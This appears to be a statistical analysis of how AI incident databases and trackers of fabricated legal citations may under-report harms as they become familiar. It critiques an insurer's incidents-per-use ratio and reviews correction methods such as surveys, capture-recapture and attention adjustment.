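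The eightfold rise in reports is evidence that harms don't simply stop being reported as they become common, because one of the most repetitive harms in the database also grew fastest. But the reporting rate could still have fallen. If malicious use grew twentyfold, for example, the rate would have dropped by 60%. Atherton told Booth that the general rise in incidents partly reflects more media scrutiny, which would raise the reporting rate.

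The two falling categories could reflect fading interest, but there is no independent measure of either. A language model sorted the incidents into categories, and its developers had not fully validated it. An AI-generated political video could count as misinformation or as malicious use, so part of the fall may come from how incidents were classified.

Scams may hold journalists' attention because each one has something new, such as a local victim or a different celebrity, and because some losses are large. Eight titles in the winter roundup give the loss of a single victim or couple. One loss was about $1,080, and the other seven exceeded $30,000. Most fraud losses in the English and Welsh crime survey were far smaller. If AI-enabled scams have a similar mix of losses, the AIID was missing most of these scams from the start, and it could not show whether small ones were becoming more common.

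AI-enabled scams could also stop appearing in the database even if people stay interested in fraud. Many AIID titles call the deepfake "purported" because nobody has confirmed that AI was used. Once most scammers use realistic fake voices and videos, a victim may not notice the technology or think it worth mentioning. The police would still record a fraud, but the database's editors would have no reason to treat it as an AI incident.

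### Counting court cases with invented citations

*Mata v. Avianca*, the airline case that made invented citations famous, ended on 22 June 2023 with a $5,000 penalty for two lawyers and their firm. According to Charlotin's list, they had cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court challenged them, they submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also made up.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it the first high-profile case of a lawyer doing this. Charlotin's list has four earlier cases, from Brazil, Australia, England and the US state of Maine, but three involved people representing themselves. Two years later, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. By then Charlotin had found 116 cases.

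Later totals come from reports of Charlotin's list by eDiscovery Today in *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), Robert in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), Bloomberg Government, and Vaquill, among others.

| Date | Cases on Charlotin's list |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 16 July 2025 | 212 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
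| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

eDiscovery Today considers whether better detection explains the growth, and asks why, in that case, nobody had found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a reasonable objection if the cases were sitting unread in court archives. But if neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer noticed a false citation in 2023, no decision mentions it, and Charlotin's method cannot find it now. Better detection in court could therefore raise the number of new cases without adding many old ones.

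### AIID entries per recorded court case

The table below estimates what share of known cases reaches the AIID. It divides the number of AIID entries on invented or misquoted authorities in court documents by the number of cases added to Charlotin's list in the same period. For the two later periods, linear interpolation between the list's dated totals gives about 259 cases at the end of July 2025, 888 at the end of January 2026 and 1,829 at the end of July 2026.

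| Period | AIID entries | Cases on Charlotin's list | Entries per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 22 June 2023 | At least 1 | 5 | At least 20 |
| August 2025 – January 2026 | 3–6 | About 630 | 0.5–1.0 |
| February – July 2026 | 11–20 | About 940 | 1.2–2.1 |

The lower counts include only entries that clearly concern court documents. The higher counts also include entries that Atherton grouped with these but that may concern other documents, such as policy papers.

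Between the first and last periods, the number of cases grew about 190-fold, while the number of entries grew 11- to 20-fold. In the formula from the first section, *a* would be about 0.5, so the entries still show the growth but understate it.

The starting figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single entry, about the most famous case. Charlotin began the list only in April 2025 and may have missed early decisions. If there were actually 20 cases by June 2023, one entry would be 5% of them, and *a* would be about 0.3. A change in who files the false citations is unlikely to explain the drop, because people representing themselves account for three of the first five cases and, by Vaquill's count, 59% of the US cases up to October 2026.

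The ratio roughly doubled between the last two periods instead of continuing to fall, mainly because editors went back and added older cases. Seven of the nine clear court entries that the AIID added from May to July 2026 concern events from 2024 or 2025. The AIID had added none from November 2025 to January 2026, although Charlotin's list grew by more than 300 cases in those months. Someone who checked the AIID in January could have concluded that its editors had stopped recording this harm.

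Charlotin's list is incomplete, so these ratios are not reporting rates. If Charlotin finds a larger share of cases than before, the ratio falls even if the AIID's coverage of the harm is unchanged.

### Which court cases still make news

One of the AIID's court entries concerns Sullivan & Cromwell, among the best-known law firms in New York, which in April 2026 reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors. Another concerns a brief from Boies Schiller, also a famous firm, and a third concerns a lawyer at the US Department of Justice. People representing themselves account for most of the known cases, but none of the nine titles from May to July mentions one.

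British coverage is similar. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case. The newspaper mentioned in passing dozens of other instances that year, mostly involving people without legal qualifications.

A large penalty can also attract attention. A federal court in Oregon imposed more than $100,000 in one case, which the German outlet heise online reported in *AI hallucinations in court*. The $5,000 penalty in *Mata* would no longer stand out. Vaquill counts 69 US cases involving lawyers with payments of at least $5,000, although some of these payments are for the other side's legal fees rather than fines. The median payment is $3,000.

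The AIID does contain some less prominent cases. More than a year after the event, for example, editors added a case about a lawyer in a dispute with Frontier Airlines. A database can therefore recover some cases that attracted little attention at the time, as long as somebody wrote about them and an editor looks for them.

Charlotin has seen interest in the subject decline. He told Robert that he gave four or five interviews a week in the list's first six months and has given fewer since, though still many. The list has grown several times over since those months. The decline is consistent with journalists losing interest as the cases became familiar, but the list was also new at first, and new projects attract interviews.

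### Are there fewer invented citations, or fewer decisions about them?

According to Robert, Charlotin recorded 462 court decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, a fall from 154 a month to about 125. By 23 November, the count for the fourth quarter was 117, or about 66 a month. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools.

At least part of the decline probably comes from delays in finding decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the list held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 of those 944 cases, or a quarter, after that.

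An earlier comment by Charlotin suggests the same thing. When the list had just over 1,400 cases, he described a plateau of "around 350, 400 decisions a quarter", as quoted in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. The first quarter's count is now 462, 16% to 32% higher. If late additions raise the third quarter's count by as much, it will reach about 435 to 500, eliminating most or all of the decline since the first quarter.

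Other counts were still rising in autumn 2026. Vaquill found 361 US cases involving lawyers in 2026 up to 10 October, compared with 207 in all of 2025. In the UK, a separate list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee had 76 cases in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Lee's list includes suspected cases, and its growth depends on when he finds them.

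A real fall in the number of decisions would not prove that lawyers and litigants were filing fewer false citations. Charlotin's list includes a case only if a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing. Bloomberg Government reports that judges have complained that false citations distract them from the merits of cases. A judge who has already written several opinions about them might ignore the false citation, give a warning at a hearing or strike out the filing in a single sentence. If judges wrote up half of the cases they noticed in the first quarter and 41% in the third, that alone would account for the recorded decline.

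No direct evidence yet shows that judges are doing this. Other changes make a written decision more likely. Lawyers used to check their opponents' citations mainly when something looked wrong, but the ABA Journal reports that judges now expect them to check more. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Such a rule could prevent false citations as well as expose them.

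The errors may also be getting harder to notice. UNC Law Library distinguishes invented cases from real cases that a filing misrepresents. Anyone can discover an invented case by searching for it, but detecting a misrepresentation requires reading the cited case. If better AI tools replace the first kind of error with the second, the number of decisions could fall faster than the number of misleading filings.

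Legal databases don't solve the problem of underreporting. In early June 2026, Charlotin's list had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had attached warnings about suspected false citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797. All three depend on a court mentioning the suspected false citations.

An independent measure would have to start with the filings themselves. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describes an audit that checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone, most of which moderators and journals had not caught. Researchers could do the same for courts by drawing a random sample of briefs each year and looking up every citation. The non-profit Free Law Project already offers free tools for checking citations against court records (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work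 Against Real Court Records*). Comparing the number of false citations in the sample with the number that judges mentioned would show whether courts were writing up a smaller share over time.

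## AI incidents per unit of use: a trend that depends on the reporting rate

If the AIID records a shrinking share of a harm, dividing its entries by the amount of AI use will make AI look safer than it is. This problem could distort a calculation in the first appendix of the insurance paper *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, where recorded incidents per unit of AI use fall by about 80% between 2023 and 2025.

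Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers a safety standard and insurance for AI agents, did the analysis. They wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. US road-death figures have a high and stable reporting rate because they come from official records of nearly every fatal crash, but no such records exist for AI harms.

### How AIUC built the ratio

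AIUC's incident index is an average of four series:

- AIID entries that involve generative or frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.
- OpenAI's disclosures, which cover notices it received under the EU's Digital Services Act, moderation actions it took on its own initiative, and content it reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.
- Anthropic's disclosures, which cover accounts it banned and content it reported to the same centre.
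- Lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, of which AIUC found 173 from 2023 to 2025 in a George Washington University database.

The usage index averages monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens (small chunks of text) that models processed, and business spending on access to models. AIUC gave spending double weight because the other measures mostly reflect consumer use.

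From a base of 1 in 2023, the incident index rose to 3.77 in 2025 and the usage index rose to 19.26. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level (3.77 ÷ 19.26). AIUC also compared AIID entries alone with business spending alone. Entries roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level.

AIUC interprets the decline as a sign that frontier AI is becoming more reliable and that users are learning where it works, but warns that three years of noisy data cannot support strong conclusions.

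### The break-even calculation

Like incidents per mile for self-driving cars, AIUC's ratio is the harm per unit of use multiplied by the reporting rate. The change in harm per unit of use is therefore the change in the ratio divided by the change in the reporting rate. The ratio fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level. If the reporting rate stayed the same, harm per unit of use also fell to 19.6%, an improvement of about 80%. If the reporting rate halved, harm per unit of use fell to 39% (0.196 ÷ 0.5), an improvement of 61%. If the reporting rate fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level, harm per unit of use did not change.

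| Reporting rate in 2025 (2023 = 100%) | Harm per unit of use, full indices | Harm per dollar, AIID entries and spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 39% | 17% |
| 30% | 65% | 29% |
| 19.6% | 100% | 44% |
| 8.7% | 225% | 100% |

On the full indices, harm per use would be unchanged if the reporting rate had fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level, as it does in the first section's example, from 5% to 1%. On AIID entries and spending, the rate would have to have fallen to 8.7% of its 2023 level. If reporting fell by more than these amounts, AI could have become more harmful per use.

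Total harm grew in every row. It rose 3.8-fold even with a constant reporting rate, 7.5-fold (3.77 ÷ 0.5) if the rate halved, and about 19-fold, as fast as use, at the break-even point.

A single reporting rate for the full indices is a simplification, because the incidents in the four series are recorded in different ways. If the companies detected a larger share of violations over time, news and court coverage would have had to fall by more than the table suggests to cancel out the improvement.

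### Why spending is a poor measure of exposure

The spending figures cover only businesses, but AIUC notes that most incidents in its index happen to consumers. For example, a teenager's conversation with a free chatbot can lead to an AIID entry without adding to business spending.

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimate that businesses spent $12.5 billion on access to models in 2025. A 25-fold increase implies spending of only about $0.5 billion in 2023, so a small error in the 2023 figure would change the result considerably. The estimate combines a survey of 495 US decision-makers with a model of the market, and leaves out models that businesses run through cloud services such as Amazon's. It appears in *2025*, a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which is an investor in Anthropic.

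Changing prices also make spending an unreliable measure of use. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, according to the spending platform Ramp. The same budget could therefore buy 69% more tokens. The drop came partly from price cuts and partly from customers choosing cheaper models.

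The price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. AIUC did not adjust for this because businesses use cheap models for routine work and expensive ones for harder tasks, rather than continuing to buy the same level of performance.

Because prices have fallen, spending understates the growth in use, which would mean that harm per use fell by more than AIUC's ratio suggests. But the number of tokens used can grow faster than the number of tasks. Gartner (2026), a research firm, estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports a roughly 320-fold increase in the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens, which models produce while working through a problem.

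If a company moves 1,000 tasks from a chatbot to an agent that uses ten times as many tokens, while the price per token halves, its spending rises fivefold. If the same number of tasks go wrong as before, incidents per dollar fall by 80%, although the tasks are no safer.

It is also unclear what should count as one opportunity for harm. An agent that spends an hour editing files has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question, so counting tasks could understate exposure. User counts, unlike token counts, don't rise when each person uses AI more. Token counts also include the AI built into Google's search results, which people may hardly notice they are using.

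The choice of measure matters less for the AIID comparison than these problems might suggest. Dividing the growth in AIID entries by the full usage index gives about 11%, compared with 8.7% when dividing by spending. However, the index includes spending and tokens, so it has some of their faults.

### Biases in the incident counts

AIUC suspects that the AIID increasingly under-reports incidents as they become routine, but it does not estimate the size of this effect or adjust its ratio for it.

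The latest year's count may also be incomplete. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AIID. AIUC consulted the database in May 2026, but editors were still adding court cases from 2025 that summer. If AIUC dated entries by when the harm happened, later additions will raise its 2025 count.

AIUC argues that company disclosures are instead biased upward. A company that invests more in detection finds more violations, even if its users behave as before. The disclosures also include harm that the company prevented, for example by banning an account before its owner could do damage. Both would inflate the incident index, so AIUC considers the measured decline in its ratio conservative.

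That argument is reasonable for bans and moderation, but less so for the notices OpenAI received under EU law. The notices depend on people choosing to complain, and people may stop complaining about content they have come to expect. The number of notices can also rise when several people report the same content.

AIUC's only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than its full ratio, which fell by an average of 56% a year. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's disclosed reports and moderation actions grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5%. Actual violations per message would have fallen by the same 12.5% if OpenAI's detection had not improved, but by 56% if it had become twice as good at detecting them. The disclosures do not show how much detection improved.

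Lawsuits have a different problem because AIUC's search included disputes over training data, such as the *Toronto Star*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. These disputes arise from building a model, so they need not become more common when more people use it. Dividing them by use can therefore produce a falling ratio even if AI is no more reliable. Lawsuits grew about threefold from 2023 to 2025, or 12.1% as much as spending.

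### What the sensitivity tests can detect

AIUC tested its result by removing one source at a time. The 2025 ratio then ranged from 11.2% of its starting value, without ChatGPT's user numbers, to 30.9%, without the AIID. AIUC also removed each of the 36 possible pairs of sources. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 tests, and AIUC concluded that no single source or pair was responsible for the decline.

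These tests can detect when one unusual source is driving a result, but not a bias that several sources share. Suppose that use and harm both grow 20-fold, so AI is no safer per use, and that the share of harms recorded by each of three databases falls to a fifth of what it was. Entries in each database grow only fourfold (20 × 0.2), so entries per unit of use fall to 20% of their earlier level. Removing any one or two of the databases still gives 20%, so the result looks robust even though the apparent improvement comes entirely from under-reporting.

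AIID entries and lawsuits could both undercount AI harms as they become familiar. A familiar type of failure may attract less news coverage, and lower public interest may give victims and lawyers less reason to pursue a case. One test is to exclude both sources and look at the trend in company disclosures alone.

AIUC did run that test, and it was the only one in which the ratio rose. The incident index reached 145.8 times its 2023 level, while use grew 19-fold. But this is not good evidence that AI became more dangerous, because the 2023 data were inadequate for comparison. OpenAI had only partial data for that year. Anthropic had no figures for banned accounts and had reported no content to the US centre, so growth in either measure can't be calculated. AIUC attributes the rise at least partly to these gaps. This was the only test that could have exposed a bias shared by news and lawsuits,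 but it had too little data to do so.

The published sensitivity figures also don't match AIUC's description of its method. If four series average 3.77, they add up to 15.08, so removing one cannot leave an average above 5.03, but AIUC reports 5.94 without the AIID. Removing two cannot leave an average above 7.54, but AIUC reports 145.8. The usage index has a similar discrepancy. AIUC may have made an undescribed adjustment for missing data. The comparison of the AIID with spending avoids this problem because it uses only two series, both with figures for 2023.

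### How much could the reporting rate have fallen?

As a rough guide, the AIID's coverage of known court cases with invented citations faded with *a* at about 0.5 in the formula from the first section. If *a* were the same for all the AIID entries that AIUC counted, the number of entries would grow with the square root of the number of harms, so a 2.2-fold rise in entries would mean a 4.7-fold rise in harms. The reporting rate would have fallen to about 46% of its 2023 level, close to the halving in the table.

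Harm per dollar would then have fallen to about 19% of its starting value, so a familiarity effect of that strength would leave most of the apparent improvement. To remove all of it, *a* would have to be about 0.76. But the estimate for court citations is very uncertain, and reporting of other harms may fade faster or slower.

Errors in reporting and exposure can also add up. If spending overstated the growth in use fivefold, as in the example of the company that switched to agents, use would have grown only fivefold and harm 4.7-fold. Together, the two errors would leave almost no improvement per use, though neither would do so alone.

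Stimulated reporting can make AI look more dangerous than it is. For chatbots and self-harm, AIID incidents per relevant conversation doubled from 2024 to 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of harmful conversations fell by nearly half.

Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate on OpenAI's own assessments, rather than news reports, of how its models responded in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They inferred that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses about 60% of the time until July 2025 and about 8% from October. This is more direct evidence of improvement than a falling number of incidents per dollar, although it covers one kind of harm and depends on the company's own measurements.

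### Fewer incidents per use, but worse ones?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports the falling ratio but also warns that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, families were suing AI companies over deaths, and a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

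A rising reporting threshold could produce a similar pattern in the record, for example if journalists stopped covering invented refund policies but still covered deaths.

Growth in use can explain why the worst recorded case became worse, even if the risk of each conversation stayed the same. If one conversation in a billion ends in a death, 100 million conversations will probably produce none, while 20 billion will produce about 20. The reporting threshold cannot explain this change, because a death would have been news in 2022 too.

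## Methods for correcting trends in AI harm

AIUC's ratio could have fallen because AI became safer or because people reported a smaller share of the harms, and nobody has measured the reporting rate needed to tell these explanations apart. Every trend based on reports has this problem, because 100 reports could come from 2,000 events at a reporting rate of 5% or from 10,000 events at 1%. More years of reports don't help, because each year adds a known number of reports but also an unknown number of events and an unknown reporting rate. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even a perfect count of reports fits many different histories of the harm.

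Any correction therefore needs information from outside the record, either about the events or about how people report them. The methods differ in where they get that information and in how easily familiarity can distort it.

### Surveys that re-estimate the reporting rate

An analyst who knows the reporting rate can divide the number of reports by that rate to get the number of events. The H1N1 flu multiplier worked this way, and crime surveys supply the rate by asking victims whether they told the police. The rate must come from the same period as the reports, so somebody has to keep measuring it.

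Mengesha and colleagues had no up-to-date complaint rate for deepfake investment scams, so they used the 4.8% rate from the consumer fraud surveys that Anderson analysed, the last of which dates from 2017. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. They multiplied both figures by about 20, which gives roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

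The estimated number of victims grew about 1.5-fold, exactly as fast as complaints, because the estimate multiplies complaints by the same number in both years. If the share of victims who complained had fallen by a quarter between the two years, the number of victims would have doubled. Mengesha and colleagues considered the data too weak to classify the trend in harm per attempted scam.

Surveys of AI harm now exist, although they don't yet measure reporting. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, used a randomly recruited panel. In late 2024, 3,513 UK residents answered questions about four online harms that may have involved AI. Some 61% had experienced false information, 58% financial fraud or scams, 58% deepfakes, and 39% content promoting violence, abuse or hate.

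These figures show that such experiences are common, but they can't be used to correct a trend in AI incidents. For each harm, at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI was involved, and seeing a deepfake is not the same as being hurt by one. The results also don't give the share of people who told a company, a regulator or a journalist.

The questions also can't measure much further growth once most people have answered yes. Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% had already encountered deepfakes, so that share can rise by at most 15 percentage points, however many more deepfakes they see. A survey designed to track a trend would ask people how often something happened in the past six months, how it harmed them, and whom they told.

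Even then, a sample of this size gives only a rough reporting rate for less common harms. Suppose 2% of 3,500 respondents, or 70 people, had lost money to an AI-enabled scam in the past six months. If seven of them had reported it, the reporting rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too wide to detect a halving. The estimated share of people who were victims would be much more precise, at 2% give or take 0.5 points. For such harms, the survey is more useful for estimating the number of victims directly than for correcting reports.

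Familiarity can also affect survey answers, since people who expect chatbots to invent things may not remember the latest example. Questions about specific events ("Did you act on an answer that turned out to be false?") are probably less affected than questions about "harm".

A survey of volunteers cannot replace a random sample. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, some of them second-hand. Such reports can show in detail what a harm looks like, but researchers cannot use them to calculate what share of users suffer it, and people may stop volunteering reports once the harm is well known.

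### Severe outcomes as a guide to the rest

Criminologists often check trends in violence against homicide, because the police record a much larger share of killings than of assaults. If one in every 1,000 assaults ends in a death, a rise from 50 deaths to 60 implies a rise from 50,000 assaults to 60,000. This method works only while the ratio stays the same. If emergency care improves, deaths can fall even when assaults do not. Similarly, COVID-19 hospital admissions in England became a poor guide to infections once a smaller share of infections was severe.

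An equivalent for AI needs an institution that records nearly every case and notes the role of AI. Records of fatal self-driving car crashes in the United States nearly meet this standard, because companies must report them. Records of deaths that follow conversations with a chatbot do not, because the authorities record the death but may never look at the chat history. Familiarity could make these cases more or less likely to be reported. Families and lawyers now have more reason to search a phone for such conversations, but journalists may lose interest in another similar death.

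Severe harms can also go uncounted. No US authority keeps a full count of wrongful arrests that follow a mistaken facial-recognition match. Mengesha and colleagues cite an American Civil Liberties Union list with two documented cases a year from 2022 to 2024. They estimate that the share of US jurisdictions whose police use the technology rose from 24% to 27% over the same period. The unchanged count doesn't show that the technology became safer, because the list includes only cases that reached the courts or the press. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend.

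Even deaths can go unrecorded. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates the number of fatal incidents that no reporting system captured from the overlap between the systems' records.

### Capture-recapture: estimating what two databases both missed

That method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them, release them and count the marked fish in a second catch. The same reasoning applies to two lists of events.

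Suppose one database has 60 entries on a harm, another has 80, and 30 events appear in both. The first database therefore contains 30 of the second one's 80 events, or 37.5%. If it also contains 37.5% of all events, its 60 entries imply a total of 160. Chapman's formula makes a small correction for low numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of events on both. In the example, N = 61 × 81 ÷ 31 − 1, or about 158. The databases hold 110 different events between them, so about 48 events are missing from both.

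The formula requires the lists to be independent, meaning that events in one list must be no more likely than other events to appear in the second. AI incident databases don't meet this requirement. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AIID and another prominent database, AIAAIC, both rely mainly on news and trade media. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM, also share many of their sources.

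Suppose that 1,000 events occur and journalists cover 160 of them. One database picks up 60 of the 160 and the other picks up 80, with 30 in common. The formula again gives 158, which is a good estimate of the number of events in the news but leaves out the other 840. The next year, the number of events doubles to 2,000, but journalists have grown used to the harm and again cover 160. The databases look the same as before, so an analyst would wrongly report no change.

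The estimate would probably be too low even for events in the news, because both databases are more likely to include prominent stories. If the databases shared 45 events instead of 30, the estimate would drop to 106.

The analyst cannot detect this problem from the result. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, with a separate ledger that gave the true total. The estimated range usually contained the true total when one of the records was not a log but the state in which the agent had left the system. With only two similar logs, the range nearly always missed the true total. A third list lets an analyst model some of the dependence between the others, but the estimate still rests on an assumption that the analyst cannot test with the data.

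For AI harms, the second list should therefore come from outside the news, for example from insurance claims, hospital records or police files. Some sources that look suitable are hard to use. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US financial regulator, but it matches them by type of risk, and capture-recapture requires matching individual events. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) classifies AI harms described in 18 months of Reddit posts, which don't depend on journalists to reach the public, but it is hard to tell whether an anonymous post and a news article describe the same case.

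Missed matches raise the estimate. If an analyst recognised only 20 of the 30 shared events, the formula would give 234 instead of 158. This is a risk with databases that sometimes split one event into several entries or merge several into one.

With suitable lists, capture-recapture can correct a misleading comparison. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) looks at ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded yearly rates were 0.57 per 100,000 for people deployed to the war and 0.38 for those who were not, a ratio of 1.5. Adding an estimate of missed cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, a ratio of 1.7. The records understated the difference because they had missed a larger share of cases among deployed personnel. Similarly, if a smaller share of AI harms is reported in the later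 of two years, recorded counts will understate that year's harm relative to the earlier year's.

### Adjusting for public attention

If incidents enter a database partly because the public is interested in them, an analyst can try to subtract the effect of that interest. Abraham and colleagues did this for 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025. Their model predicts the number of incidents in month t:

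ln(expected incidents) = α + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃ × attention + ln(exposure)

The researchers measured attention with the Google Trends index of worldwide searches for "deepfake". Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the software site GitHub had given to eight face-swapping and voice-cloning tools. They halved each star's weight every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use. They then compared the actual number of incidents with the model's prediction and treated any excess as a sign of higher risk.

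An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts found one in March 2022. Adjusted risk was below average before that date and above average over the following 43 months. Abraham and colleagues take this as evidence that risk rose a year before the raw number of incidents surged in 2023.

The date is less certain than the increase. The paper links the date to the release of tools such as Roop, but its appendix associates Roop with a surge in 2023. In tests with different decay rates for the GitHub stars, the main break moved to September 2021 or February 2022. With a more sensitive setting, the algorithm divided the series into five periods, and the first with above-average risk began in January 2023.

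The effect of attention is uncertain too. A 24-point rise in the search index (which runs from 0 to 100) was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), so the data are also compatible with no effect.

A more basic problem is that harm may itself affect attention. If a wave of scams leads people to search for "deepfake", adjusting for searches removes part of the increase the analyst wants to measure. Suppose scams increase by 88%, which raises incidents in the database from 10 to about 19 a month and searches by 24 points. With exposure and the time trend unchanged, an analyst using the model would attribute the whole increase in incidents to attention and find no change in risk.

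Reports can also create attention. Abraham and colleagues note that four days after the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the *Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study". They accept that no statistical adjustment can fully separate the spread of deepfakes from people's extra vigilance about them.

The model is also badly suited to finding a familiarity effect. Searches measure interest in a word, whereas the reporting rate depends on whether victims speak up and editors cover the next case. The terms β₁t and β₂t² let expected incidents follow a smooth curve over time. This curve can fit a gradual fall in the reporting rate as easily as a gradual rise in harm, so the adjusted series mostly shows departures from the curve.

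Adjusting for exposure can also hide growth. From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any of the four earlier periods. But the adjusted risk was close to average because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the actual risk had returned to normal.

A better test would use changes in attention that have nothing to do with deepfakes, as the study of disaster coverage did with the Olympic Games. If the AIID gains fewer deepfake incidents whenever a big unrelated story dominates the news, the size of the drop shows how much its counts depend on competition for coverage. This test would not measure a slow loss of interest in deepfakes.

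### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm does not use a reporting rate at all. They built it from data on use:

| Step | Figures | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, about 850 million in December 2025 | Use grew in a straight line between known dates |
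| Weekly US users of all chatbots | About 34 million, rising to 243 million | About 18% of users are in the US, and shares of web traffic match shares of users |
| Share with a relevant conversation each week | 0.15% | The share was the same on every chatbot throughout both years |
| Share of responses that were harmful | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's results on difficult test conversations apply to ordinary ones and to other companies' chatbots |

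The first three rows give the exposure, about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Multiplying each month's exposure by the last row gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%.

The 0.15% figure, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is the share of users active in a given week whose conversations include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at about 1.2 million people a week, out of roughly 800 million users.

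Such a small share is hard to measure. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those false alarms would equal two-thirds of the published figure. The company says that its estimate may change substantially and that later measurements may not be comparable.

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues applied it to all of 2024 and 2025. If the true share had been 0.10% in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, exposure would have grown 4.5-fold instead of threefold, and harm 2.5-fold instead of 1.7-fold. The harmful share would be the same, because the percentage affects exposure and harm equally.

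The harmful share depends on the last row of the table, which is the least reliable. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high.

The trend could still be right if responses improved as much in ordinary use as in the tests. There is some support for this in the last step, a 60% drop from 20% to 8%. OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65% less common in actual use.

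The larger drop, from 60% to 20%, came when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. The evidence for this drop is mixed. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, while the table implies 87% fewer. If the clinicians' figure is right and the number of users grew steadily, the harmful share would still have fallen between the two years, but only by about 20% to 30%, a much smaller improvement than the table implies. The number of harmful conversations would have grown 2.1- to 2.4-fold.

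This estimate does not rely on reports from victims or journalists, so a drop in news coverage as harms become familiar cannot distort it. However, a change in how OpenAI detects or defines these conversations could distort the estimate.

### Common harms return as summary stories

Mengesha and colleagues also counted the same harm in the two incident databases. After they removed duplicates and general stories from AIM, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with totals of one and four harms respectively. They note that this increase agrees with the direction of their main estimate, but so few cases are weak support. If each case were equally likely to fall in either year, there would be a 31% chance of at least three of the four falling in 2025.

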